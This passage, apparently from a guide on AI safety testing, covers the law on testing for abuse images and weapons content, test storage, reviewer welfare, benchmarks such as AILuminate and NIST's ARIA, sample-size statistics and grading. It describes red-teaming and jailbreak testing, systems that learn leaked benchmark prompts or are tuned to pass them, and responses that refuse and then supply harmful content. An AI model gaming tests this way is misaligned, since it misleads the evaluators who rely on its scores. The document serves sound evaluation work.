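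The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible authorised testers. The memorandum adds that the Secretary of State could authorise officials in the Home Office or other departments. Parliament will not vote on individual authorisations, which the government regards as essentially contractual or regulatory matters.

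The conditions remain largely unwritten. The Act allows the government to attach conditions to an authorisation, to suspend or withdraw it, to charge fees that recover its costs, and to make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions. The minister promised rigorous oversight and "strict mandatory operational safeguards" during the Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). An expert group is to help design the arrangements. Its job includes protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks of illegal content and supporting researchers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

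All this depends on regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve in draft. The power to make them came into force on 29 June 2026, but the government does not seem to have published any by early December. Without them there is no defence, so a developer in London who generates CSAM in a test is in the same legal position as before the Act. A company that reads only the November 2025 announcements could easily get this wrong.

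### Permission or duty

The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reported that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the reform but said testing should be mandatory.

The objection has force. Companies have a reason not to test voluntarily, because they may find a problem that is expensive to fix and could no longer say they never knew about it. Probably only careful developers would use the British defence. But a duty to test for CSAM would need authorised testers, agreed methods and some way of dealing with small developers who have no secure facilities, and none of these is ready. A sensible compromise would be to require evidence from lawful indirect tests now, and reserve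 direct generation for a few authorised bodies.

British law already puts some indirect pressure on developers to test whether their tools can generate fake intimate images of adults. Since 29 June 2026, it has been an offence to make or supply a generator of such images, with a maximum sentence of three years. A person counts as making a generator if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think so. The accused has a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use of the tool without the consent of the person shown. The Act does not require testing, but the maker of an image editor would find this defence hard to prove with no test results at all.

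### Intimate images in US and EU law

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including realistic AI-made fakes. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

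The Act makes publishing the crime, so a red team that makes a fake nude of an adult in a sealed test environment and shows it to nobody outside is unlikely to break it. State laws may go further, though, and the person shown could still sue. The Act doesn't require developers to test anything, and an image generator that doesn't let users share pictures with each other may fall outside the removal duty. Britain's 2026 Act has a similar 48-hour rule for user-to-user and search services, but in England and Wales creating the fake is itself an offence if the adult shown has not consented. Tests with photographs of consenting adults avoid the problem in both countries.

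In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to prohibit AI systems that make CSAM or non-consensual intimate images under the EU's AI Act. The ban would cover systems built for that purpose and systems put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it. Companies would have until 2 December 2026 to comply. As with the British defence, it would be difficult to demonstrate "reasonable measures" without testing. Providers should work from the final published text, since details could change before the deal becomes law.

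A separate EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise the sharing of intimate deepfakes. Like the Take It Down Act, it mainly targets people who make images available to others.

Criminal liability for the tests themselves remains a matter of national law in Europe, and individuals can be at risk. Mojica-Hanke and Goger (2026) analysed scenarios under German law in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*. They found that when a user generates CSAM, independent developers, researchers and company representatives may also face criminal consequences. The outcome may depend on the type of image, the model's intended purpose and the provider's content moderation policies. A provider can document the last two before release. The study concerns images that users make, but it is also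 relevant to researchers who publish a model after testing it poorly.

### Reporting what a test produces

A US online provider that becomes aware of apparent CSAM on its service must promptly report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the national CyberTipline. Pfefferkorn notes in a Techdirt article that the law doesn't require providers to search for it. Legislators wrote these rules for companies that find other people's crimes on their servers. The rules fit badly when a company's own staff produced the image wholly or partly on purpose, and it is uncertain whether a firm that only builds models counts as a provider.

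Reporting is usually still the safer course, and the report should say that the image came from testing. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), from the US association of state attorneys general (NAAG), states that NCMEC received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 400,000 in 2025, of which it identified more than 182,000 as actionable. An unexplained test image adds to that load. At worst, an investigator spends days looking for a child who doesn't exist, or opens a case against the tester.

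The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies working on child safety, has a template for telling NCMEC that reported material came from testing. Its paper *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* recommends setting up reporting protocols so that teams can test with more confidence, and keeping realistic testing within legal limits. The protocol should name the person who files the report, the lawyer who must be told first, and the point at which testing stops. Labelling a report honestly does not give the company immunity, but it creates a dated record of good faith, which matters if a prosecutor later asks what the company was doing.

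Once a provider reports material to NCMEC, the REPORT Act of 2024 also requires it to preserve the contents of the report for one year. According to Mithani, the Act lengthened the retention period because the earlier one was so short that investigators had struggled to pursue cases. Deleting everything immediately may therefore be wrong after a report, although it is right for most accidental outputs of other kinds. The preserved copy belongs in a sealed store that the red team cannot open.

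### Weapons questions that few people may write

Some of the knowledge needed to test a model properly for CBRN information is secret or subject to export controls, although text about a pathogen or a reactor is rarely illegal to possess.

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapon design information from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, and only people with the right clearance may handle it. Export rules cover a wider set of technical data on weapons and on equipment with both civilian and military uses. They also apply inside the country, because showing controlled data to a foreign national in an American office counts as an export. The export rules generally exempt published information.

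An AI company may want test questions that distinguish a model with real weapons knowledge from one with only encyclopedia-level knowledge. Specialists are the best people to write them, but they may have learned the relevant facts under a duty of secrecy. If they use those facts, most of the company's engineers can't see the questions, and an international team may be unable to share the file. Anyone can use a test written only from published sources, but it may miss what the company most wants to know.

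Grading nuclear outputs is harder still, because a cleared physicist who marks a model's answer as correct confirms a secret to everyone who sees the mark. Even a score for each topic can reveal information, since an outsider can use it to judge which of the model's statements to believe. This is why governments test nuclear content themselves or with a developer under special arrangements, and why public reports of such tests contain so little. An ordinary tester who finds an output that looks like restricted design information should isolate it and take advice from the responsible authority rather than circulate it for a second opinion.

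### Storage and deletion

Where possible, the safest way to test for illegal images is to end the test at the refusal decision, as the newsletter company does, so that the system never finishes an image and there is nothing to store. Other tests need storage rules before the first input. Those rules have to cover places that people forget, such as automatic backups, logging tools that send samples of output to a dashboard, and language models used as graders, which may belong to another company. Sending an illegal image to another company's model could amount to distribution, so graders for such content should run on the tester's own machines.

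Only named people should have access to the outputs, with a log of who opened what. They shouldn't be able to download files or send them to a personal device. Outputs must also stay out of training data for later models, unless the organisation has decided to include them and has a lawful reason.

Retention is a compromise between security and evidence. Auditors need to see outputs to regrade them, which is a reason to keep hateful text and false claims at least until the next audit. That reason is much weaker for intimate images of real people, and it does not justify keeping CSAM. For both kinds of image, a tester can usually keep the input identifier, model version, time, verdict and reference number of any report, and delete the image once no legal duty requires keeping it. Later auditors then have to trust the original verdict, but having two graders assess the image independently before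 deletion reduces this problem. Hazardous CBRN text falls between these cases. Auditors may need the full answer, but it should be kept in a restricted store with an expiry date.

### Protecting the people who look

Someone still has to read or watch much of this material. NIST suggests assessing harm to the health and wellbeing of people exposed to sexually explicit, offensive or violent material while training and maintaining a system (Generative AI Profile, action MS-2.6-001).

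Most of the evidence comes from content moderators, who do similar work for social media companies. Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*, surveyed moderators and found that more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing content more often reported more distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma, and support from colleagues weakened the link. A survey at one point in time can't establish that the content caused the distress, but if it did, we would expect distress to rise with exposure, as it does here.

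Court cases report more severe harm, but among less representative groups. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a claim by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who were suing over their working conditions. People who join a lawsuit are more likely to be ill than their colleagues, so neither case gives a rate of illness for all moderators.

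Red teamers may face an additional strain. Pendse and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that besides seeing abuse, red teamers have to play the abuser, sometimes for hours, to find out how the model responds. The paper compares their work with that of actors, conflict photographers and moderators, and suggests borrowing protective habits from those professions. There is still little research on red teamers themselves.

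Some protections for reviewers cost almost nothing. *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) reports that showing images in greyscale significantly reduced their emotional impact on working reviewers, while blurring them completely made the job difficult. A testing team can start with greyscale thumbnails and let the reviewer decide when to see more. It can also let people refuse a category of content without giving a reason, limit the hours spent on the worst material, and pay for counselling that doesn't report back to the employer. Contractors need the same protections as staff, since they often review most of the material.

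## Choosing test inputs and the number of tests

Once a team knows what it may generate and keep, it has to decide which inputs to send the system and how many times. It can take inputs from a fixed benchmark, have a red team write them, or draw them from real use. Results from each source measure different things, and readers of test reports often confuse them.

### Benchmarks, red teams and samples of real use

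A benchmark is the best source of test inputs for comparing two versions of a model, because the inputs stay the same. But the violation rate depends on how hard the writers made the inputs, so a rate of 2 per cent on one benchmark may be worse than 5 per cent on another.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. It describes most red-team exercises as having four steps. Organisers gather critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to elicit bad behaviour, and analyse the evidence to fix faults and test later models. Experts bring knowledge that other testers lack. Public events bring in more kinds of people, but Singh and colleagues object that participants can only evaluate systems companies have already built.

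Software can also search for test inputs. According to the Tech Coalition, automated red teaming has broader coverage and gives more quantitative results, while people are better at finding entirely new types of attack.

A sample of real use is the only one of these sources that directly estimates how often users encounter harmful content. The tester grades a random sample of conversations and applies the rate of harmful content to the traffic they came from. There is no traffic before release, so the nearest substitute is a field test, in which recruited people use the product for ordinary tasks.

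| Source | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How often does the system fail on these inputs, and is this version better than the last? | The writers chose the mix of inputs |
| Red team | Can someone make it fail, and how? | The count depends on skill, time and luck |
| Sample of real use | How often do users meet violations? | Rare violations need very large samples |

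A red team looks for failures, so the number it finds cannot be used to estimate how often users will encounter them. That number also depends on how long the team keeps adjusting its inputs. In one preliminary analysis, the testing company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its automated prompts from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five rounds of adjustment, although the system had not become more dangerous. A team that stopped early would have reported a far lower figure.

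The total number of attempts matters too. The Tech Coalition gives the example of a test that produces 500 harmful outputs. The failure rate is 50 per cent if the testers made 1,000 attempts and 0.005 per cent if they made 10 million. Both rates describe only the testers' attempts. The number of harmful outputs may also rise from one year to the next because the testers have improved, which is a good reason not to reward companies for reporting few failures.

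Random samples of traffic have the opposite problem, because they can miss rare failures. The newsletter company from the earlier example expects 400,000 chats a month and will tolerate four lesser hateful texts. If the true number were 40, a random sample of 1,000 chats would miss all of them about nine times in ten.

The company can do better by sampling heavily from chats that its filter has flagged. If the filter flags 2,000 chats, and reviewers read 500 of them and find ten violations, they can estimate that the flagged chats contain 40 violations in total. This is a good estimate of what the filter catches. But if the reviewers also read 500 of the 398,000 unflagged chats and find nothing, there could still be as many as 2,400 violations among them, for reasons explained below, so the estimate of what the filter misses is very poor.

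The sources work best together. For the earlier formula for expected monthly violations, N × p × v, testers can estimate p (the share of requests that seek forbidden content) from a traffic sample and get a rough value for v (the share of those requests that the system complies with) from a benchmark. They can also add the red team's discoveries to the benchmark to catch old faults that return.

### AILuminate, a large benchmark with hidden prompts

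Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe the most elaborate public benchmark of this kind. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that began with speed tests for AI hardware and software, built it with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. It tests general-purpose chatbots on 12 categories of hazard:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons, which means CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives.
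- **Non-physical:** intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate and privacy.
- **Contextual:** sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, finance, health and law.

The MLCommons benchmark covers NIST's four classes of content unevenly. Its weapons and hate categories match NIST's fairly well. Its category for sex-related crimes includes sharing intimate images without consent, but the benchmark is text-only, so it cannot test whether an image generator makes such images. Misinformation is covered least well. For specialised advice, MLCommons tells graders to check for a refusal or a disclaimer and to ignore whether the answer is true, so a chatbot could pass after giving the wrong date for an election if it also recommended that the user verify it.

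Version 1.0 has 24,000 English prompts, which MLCommons split at random into a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Three contractors wrote the prompts to imitate two kinds of user who are not expert attackers. One asks for harmful material outright, and the other knows a little about safeguards and offers a misleading excuse. Developers can use the practice set to find problems, while the official set stays hidden. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the official set.

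A group of language models grades the responses, and people check a small share. A system's score is the percentage of its responses that violate the standard. For every grade except Excellent, MLCommons divides this score by a reference score, which is the worse score of the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns Very Good, between 0.5 and 1.5 Good, from 1.5 to 3 Fair, and 3 or more Poor. Excellent requires that no more than 0.1 per cent of responses violate the standard, regardless of the reference score.

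If the reference system's score is 2 per cent, a chatbot with 350 violations in 12,000 responses, or 2.9 per cent, would still get Good. The grade therefore means that the chatbot is about as safe as a good small open model, which may not be safe enough for a particular product. A chatbot's grade can also fall as the reference models improve, even if its behaviour doesn't change.

The safety benchmark is still at version 1 for English. In February 2025, MLCommons (2025) announced version 1.1, which added French. MLCommons now also lists Chinese, but says on the same page that Chinese support is in development.

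MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English grades for 15 systems. Four got Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none reached Excellent. Mistral Large got Fair on its own and Good with an output filter, which supports the earlier advice to test the finished product. The systems date from around 2024, so the grades are of little use for choosing a model in December 2026. The wider family of AILuminate benchmarks has since covered 109 models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

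In the French round, systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA qualified for inclusion but were left out because their providers either prohibited benchmarking or asked for the results to be omitted. MLCommons also warns that its tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal weaknesses but a good grade does not establish safety. MLCommons' newest addition, the *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, supports this warning, since 35 of 39 unnamed systems got a lower grade under adversarial prompts than under ordinary ones.

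### ARIA, three kinds of test on the same applications

NIST's ARIA pilot was much smaller, but it compared methods directly. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested in three scenarios. The scenarios were harmless stand-ins for real risks, so testers could record everything they saw. Plot spoilers for a television series stood in for private or dangerous information. A meal planner that had to respect dietary needs represented risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. A travel planner represented the risk that a model confidently states falsehoods.

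NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing, each with its own purpose. Model testers sent three to eight fixed prompts per scenario to confirm claimed capabilities. Red teamers stressed the application by trying to break its rules. Field testers received an everyday goal, such as planning a trip, and chatted until they had what they needed, so that the evaluation could examine how people engage with the application in regular use.

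A broken rule could mean either that the application released forbidden content or that it withheld permitted content, so over-refusal counted as a failure from the start. Assessors annotated 508 dialogues, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. NIST (2025) published these example scores:

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
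|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because their tasks differ. Comparing the levels within each application is more informative, and a different level gave the worst score for each one. With the fixed prompts alone, the travel planner would have looked almost free of risk. A red team alone would have missed how badly the meal planner handled a few ordinary requests about a barbecue, some of which mentioned an allergy or another dietary need.

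In the spoiler task, field testing gave the worst score because users' own opinions produced a risk score of 5.00, compared with 3.58 from assessors who read the same kind of dialogue. For the other two applications, users saw less risk than the assessors. A user who has not seen the series can't tell whether a plot detail is true, and a traveller may not notice an invented landmark, so neither group's view is obviously right.

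I would not lean hard on the numbers.

Model testing used three to eight fixed prompts per scenario, so a single bad answer can change a score substantially. The scores also combine judgements of risk and usefulness. The pilot is valuable for its design, which let NIST see that the three methods disagreed about the same product.

### Whether a benchmark measures the right thing

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues responded by running five fixed benchmarks on 24 models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still calls developers' reporting on responsible AI benchmarks sparse.

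A team with that many to choose from needs some way to reject the unsuitable ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which public bodies from ten members including the US, Britain and the EU produced, builds on NIST's AI 800-2 draft and takes three design principles from it:

- **Comparability:** use the same scoring rules and graders for every system.
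- **External validity:** make the test resemble the conditions of real use.
- **Cost control:** weigh extra items and repeat runs against the budget.

According to the document, evaluators should also read some of the test items and explain why success on them bears on the real-world question. AILuminate's election prompts show why this matters, since someone who saw only the category's name might take a high score as evidence of accuracy. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, offers a method for auditing benchmarks prompt by prompt to determine which capabilities they actually measure.

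The NIST draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals and qualify their claims, according to ExecutiveGov. For example, the newsletter company could report that version 3 of its chatbot, with filters on, broke the hate policy in 12 of 3,000 single English requests. Saying "Our chatbot is 99.6 per cent safe" would claim far more from the same data. The International Network's advice mostly concerns capability tests and explicitly excludes refusal testing and red teaming, so safety testers who apply it to those methods are going beyond its stated scope.

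### Leaked test items

A benchmark loses its value if the system has been trained on its questions. Developers may include them in the training data deliberately, or a web crawler may collect them by accident. The model can then learn to refuse those particular prompts while still complying with similar ones, which lowers its violation rate without making it safer.

Keeping test items private reduces the risk. A new NIST evaluation programme withholds its test data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy is hard to maintain, though, because testing a model that runs on the developer's servers requires sending the hidden prompts there, where they may be logged. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways their benchmark could fail. To prevent gaming, MLCommons also bars providers from tuning a system to refuse the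 benchmark's topics selectively, and requires the product they advertise to match the one tested. Violations can lead to a permanent ban.

An organisation can easily set up a hidden test set by writing one pool of prompts, splitting it at random, giving engineers one half and sealing the other for release decisions. If the system does much better on the half that engineers have seen, it has probably learned those particular prompts. Without a random split, the difference might arise because the sealed prompts are harder. Once engineers have studied a failure from the sealed half, that prompt belongs in the engineers' half and the team needs a new sealed prompt to replace it.

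### Languages, long conversations, images and harmless look-alikes

Many test sets consist of single typed requests in English, and real use is more varied.

**Languages.** Translating an English benchmark is a start, but translated prompts can miss local slurs and political context. MLCommons commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes with the help of journalists, social workers and psychologists, partly because its main suppliers relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of the culture. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian reasoning test when the questions were in a regional dialect. The test didn't measure refusals, but the result is a good reason to check whether they also weaken in dialects.

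**Conversations.** A request may look harmless until the tester reads the messages before it. AILuminate's safety test has only single exchanges. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models for *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which shows that longer tests are feasible at scale. The models avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1 per cent of evaluations. The benchmark covers effects on users' wellbeing and learning, and this figure does not compare long conversations with short ones, so conversation length may not explain the result. Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones.

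A picture and a sentence can each be harmless alone but dangerous together, as when someone sends a photograph of a bleach bottle and asks whether to drink the contents. In a pilot of such combinations, Ghosh and colleagues found unsafe responses from commercial systems in under 1 per cent of cases and from open systems in up to 14 per cent. Some open systems were "safe by accident" because they misunderstood the request, so a more capable version could respond unsafely. For image generators, the researchers built a separate pilot set of 774 direct and indirect prompts, 486 on sexually explicit content and 288 on violence.

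**Harmless look-alikes.** To measure over-refusal, testers write legitimate requests that share words or themes with forbidden ones. Examples include a nurse's question about poisoning, a history teacher's about propaganda, and a parent's about a photograph of a child at the beach. XSTest, one of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety, includes requests of this type. AILuminate's score counts only unsafe responses, so it does not measure over-refusal. The most useful look-alikes are each paired with a harmful request that differs in one relevant respect, because a system that treats both the same way is reacting to the vocabulary.

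### How many tests are enough

A result of zero violations is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the true violation rate is p and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no violations in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the upper 95 per cent bound, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 1,000 clean tests, the bound is about 0.3 per cent. For 3,000 it is about 0.1 per cent, which still allows 1,000 violations in a million such requests. The bound rises quickly if the test finds anything:

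| Violations found | Upper bound after 1,000 tests | Upper bound after 3,000 tests | Tests needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.10% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.47% | 0.16% | about 4,750 |
| 2 | 0.63% | 0.21% | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 1.05% | 0.35% | about 10,500 |

The newsletter company's image editor accepted none of 600 forbidden requests sent directly. That meets the hard gate of zero acceptances, but the upper bound on the true acceptance rate is 0.5 per cent. If users make 100 attempts a month to undress someone, the editor could still produce an image every two months on average. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, and a larger sample would not guarantee that.

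AILuminate's Excellent grade has the same problem. Its limit of 0.1 per cent is 12 violations in the full set of 12,000 prompts, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. In a single hazard category, the limit is one violation in 1,000 prompts, and a system that produces none could still have a true rate three times the limit.

The team should fix the number of tests in advance. If it stops as soon as the result looks good, or keeps adding tests until a bad result improves, the bounds no longer hold.

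Comparing two versions usually takes more tests than checking one. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two true violation rates. For a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the standard formula for the number of tests per version is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The team needs about 2,300 tests of each version to tell a rate of 1 per cent from 2 per cent, but only about 200 to tell 10 per cent from 20 per cent. With 1,000 tests of each version, the team would detect an increase from 1 to 2 per cent less than half the time, and could easily report that an update made no significant difference when it had doubled the rate. Sending the same prompts to both versions and comparing the verdicts pair by pair can reduce the number of tests needed.

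The same calculation applies to over-refusal. The newsletter company allows its chatbot to refuse at most 5 per cent of legitimate voting questions, and it requires the upper end of the margin of error to be below that limit. If it tests 600 such questions and uses a two-sided 95 per cent interval, it can accept at most 19 refusals, or 3.2 per cent.

None of these figures allows for mistakes in grading, which can matter more than sample size when violations are rare.

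### Repeated prompts and the NIST models

The formulas assume that tests are independent, and testers often break that assumption to save money. A generative model's answers to the same prompt vary, so it makes sense to run each prompt several times. But ten answers to one prompt tend to be similar, so they provide less information than one answer to each of ten different prompts.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same prompt. ρ is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always agree. Suppose a team runs 100 prompts ten times each and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 outputs provide as much information as about 180 independent ones. If all 1,000 are clean, the upper bound is about 1.7 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. More runs of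 the same prompts would add little, since even an unlimited number would provide only as much information as 200 independent outputs.

Small rewordings of one prompt make a test set look larger than it is. Ghosh and colleagues call this "bulking" and propose reporting sample size as the number of root prompts and templates. A vendor that advertises 50,000 test prompts may have started from 500 ideas. Turns within a conversation are also related, so it is usually better to count conversations than turns.

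NIST AI 800-3 covers this more generally. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises it, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The same distinction applies to violation rates. Running 100 prompts ten times each can measure the rate on those 100 prompts quite precisely. The figure of 180 applies when the team wants to draw conclusions about similar prompts that it did not write, as it nearly always does in safety testing.

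NIST demonstrates how to estimate generalised accuracy with generalised linear mixed models, a type of regression that gives each question its own difficulty and each system its own ability. It applied them to 22 language models on three capability benchmarks. The regression separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question, which helps a tester choose between adding prompts and adding repeats. Systems averaged roughly 83 per cent both on a task about reading small tables and on one about logical fallacies, but they answered each table question more consistently, so repeating the table questions would have added less information.

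The method often gives narrower intervals than simple averages, but it requires extra assumptions that the evaluator has to check. It will probably help less with the rarest and most serious violations. If a test of 3,000 prompts produces two failures, the results vary too little for a regression to be useful, and the team learns more by writing new prompts based on the two that produced failures.

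## Grading the outputs

The sample-size formulas assume that every verdict is correct. If 1 per cent of outputs break the policy and a grader wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones, most of the recorded violations will be mistakes, however many prompts the team runs. Ghosh and colleagues consider grader error the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate's scores, though they say other sources may also be substantial.

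### From output to recorded violation

A rubric turns the written policy into questions that a grader can answer about a single output. For the newsletter company's hate policy, the questions might be whether the text refers to a group with a listed characteristic, whether it demeans that group or calls for harm to it, and whether it does so in its own voice. Answering separate questions takes longer than giving a single yes or no, but it shows which point two graders disagreed about.

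Graders see the request and the earlier conversation along with the output, but they shouldn't know which version of the system produced it, because someone who expects the new version to be safer may grade it more leniently. A second person grades the output without seeing the first verdict, and a senior reviewer settles any disagreement. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, used a similar process on a sample of 3,000 outputs. Eighteen bilingual annotators worked from written definitions and examples, some outputs went to more than one annotator, and a senior reviewer decided the final labels.

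The original verdicts are worth keeping alongside the final one because the team needs them to measure agreement and to find disputed outputs, which show where the rubric needs another example. NIST also suggests documenting the instructions given to annotators (MS-2.8-002).

Even careful graders are inconsistent. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in ten languages by AI safety institutes and other public bodies. Annotators sometimes changed their verdict when they saw the same prompt again, and the organisers had to add a "not applicable" label for outputs that fitted no category. Slipping a few graded outputs back into the queue takes little effort and shows how often graders contradict themselves.

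The last step is to score severity. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated graders, scores outputs from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and treats 3 and above as harmful. Its labellers ignored whether the content was accurate or would work. Such a scale measures how willingly the system complied, not how much harm the output could do. A mild insult written without reservation scores 5, while a call for violence with disclaimers may score 3. The newsletter company has different limits for severe and lesser hateful text, so it has to score how severe the content is.

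### Refusals that contain harm, and compliance that doesn't

Many tests simply count refusals, because a refusal is easy to recognise. But a system can refuse a request and then fulfil it. Vij and colleagues found responses in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Telugu and Kiswahili that opened with a warning and then gave partial or suggestive harmful instructions. A grader who reads only the warning will record these responses as safe.

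Graders also often count an attack as successful when the output is useless. A system may accept a forbidden request but then misunderstand it, produce gibberish or give an answer that would never work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier research in which a large share of supposedly successful attacks had produced invented or useless instructions.

In an invented example, a chatbot receives 1,000 forbidden requests and refuses 900 of them, but 20 of the refusals contain forbidden material. Of the 100 answers that aren't refusals, 60 are harmless and 40 contain forbidden material. Counting every non-refusal as a violation gives a rate of 10 per cent. The true rate is 6 per cent, and this method misses the third of violations that are in refusals. An update that made the chatbot apologise more often could raise the number of refusals without removing any violations.

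Whether a wrong answer counts as a violation depends on the kind of content. A false polling date is a violation because it is wrong, while a hateful paragraph does harm whether or not its facts are right. An error in an answer to a weapons question may make the answer useless, though usually only a specialist can tell whether it does. Recording the attempt is still worthwhile, because a more capable version of the model might succeed.

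The remedy is to grade refusal and harm separately. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) scored each response once for whether it declined and once for whether it gave usable harmful content.

NIST addresses this concern more generally in action MS-2.13-001. It asks organisations to create measurement error models, which describe how a recorded figure can differ from the true one, and to demonstrate "construct validity", meaning that a metric captures the concept it stands for. The share of requests refused is a reasonable measure of over-refusal when the requests are legitimate, but a poor measure of harm when they are forbidden.

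### People, classifiers and language models

| Grader | Cost per output | Consistency | Exposure to harmful material | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Highest | Varies between people and from day to day | Direct | Fatigue, missed coded language, gaps in specialist knowledge |
| Trained classifier | Lowest | Usually the same verdict for the same text | Mainly for the people who label its training data | Reacting to vocabulary; failing on unfamiliar content |
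| Language model | In between | Can change with wording, language or style | Mainly for the people who check it | Being swayed by tone; applying its own idea of "safe" |

Language models have become popular graders because a tester can change the rubric by rewriting a prompt, whereas a classifier usually needs new training data. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that sending harmful queries to commercial models for judgement often led to account suspensions. A model may also favour outputs from its own developer's systems. Vij and colleagues therefore chose a grader from a different family than the two models they tested, and MLCommons uses a group of graders for AILuminate. It keeps the group's membership secret so that no developer can install the same graders as a filter and get a perfect score.

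Human graders may be harder to replace when prompts include images. Ghosh and colleagues tested automatic graders on responses to combined images and text, and none accurately reproduced the human verdicts. That pilot dates from early 2025, so newer graders may do better.

Automation doesn't end human exposure either, because the flagged and disputed outputs that people still read include the worst material.

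### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two graders each flag 30 of 1,000 outputs, and 15 of those outputs are flagged by both. They agree on 970 outputs, or 97 per cent, yet each flags only half of the outputs the other flagged. If each had flagged 30 outputs at random, they would still have agreed on about 94.2 per cent, because nearly every output goes unflagged.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance,

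κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here κ is (0.970 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.48. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to more than two graders.

When almost every verdict is the same, a few disagreements can lower kappa or alpha towards zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends reporting these measures together with the raw percentage of agreement.

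### How well model graders match people

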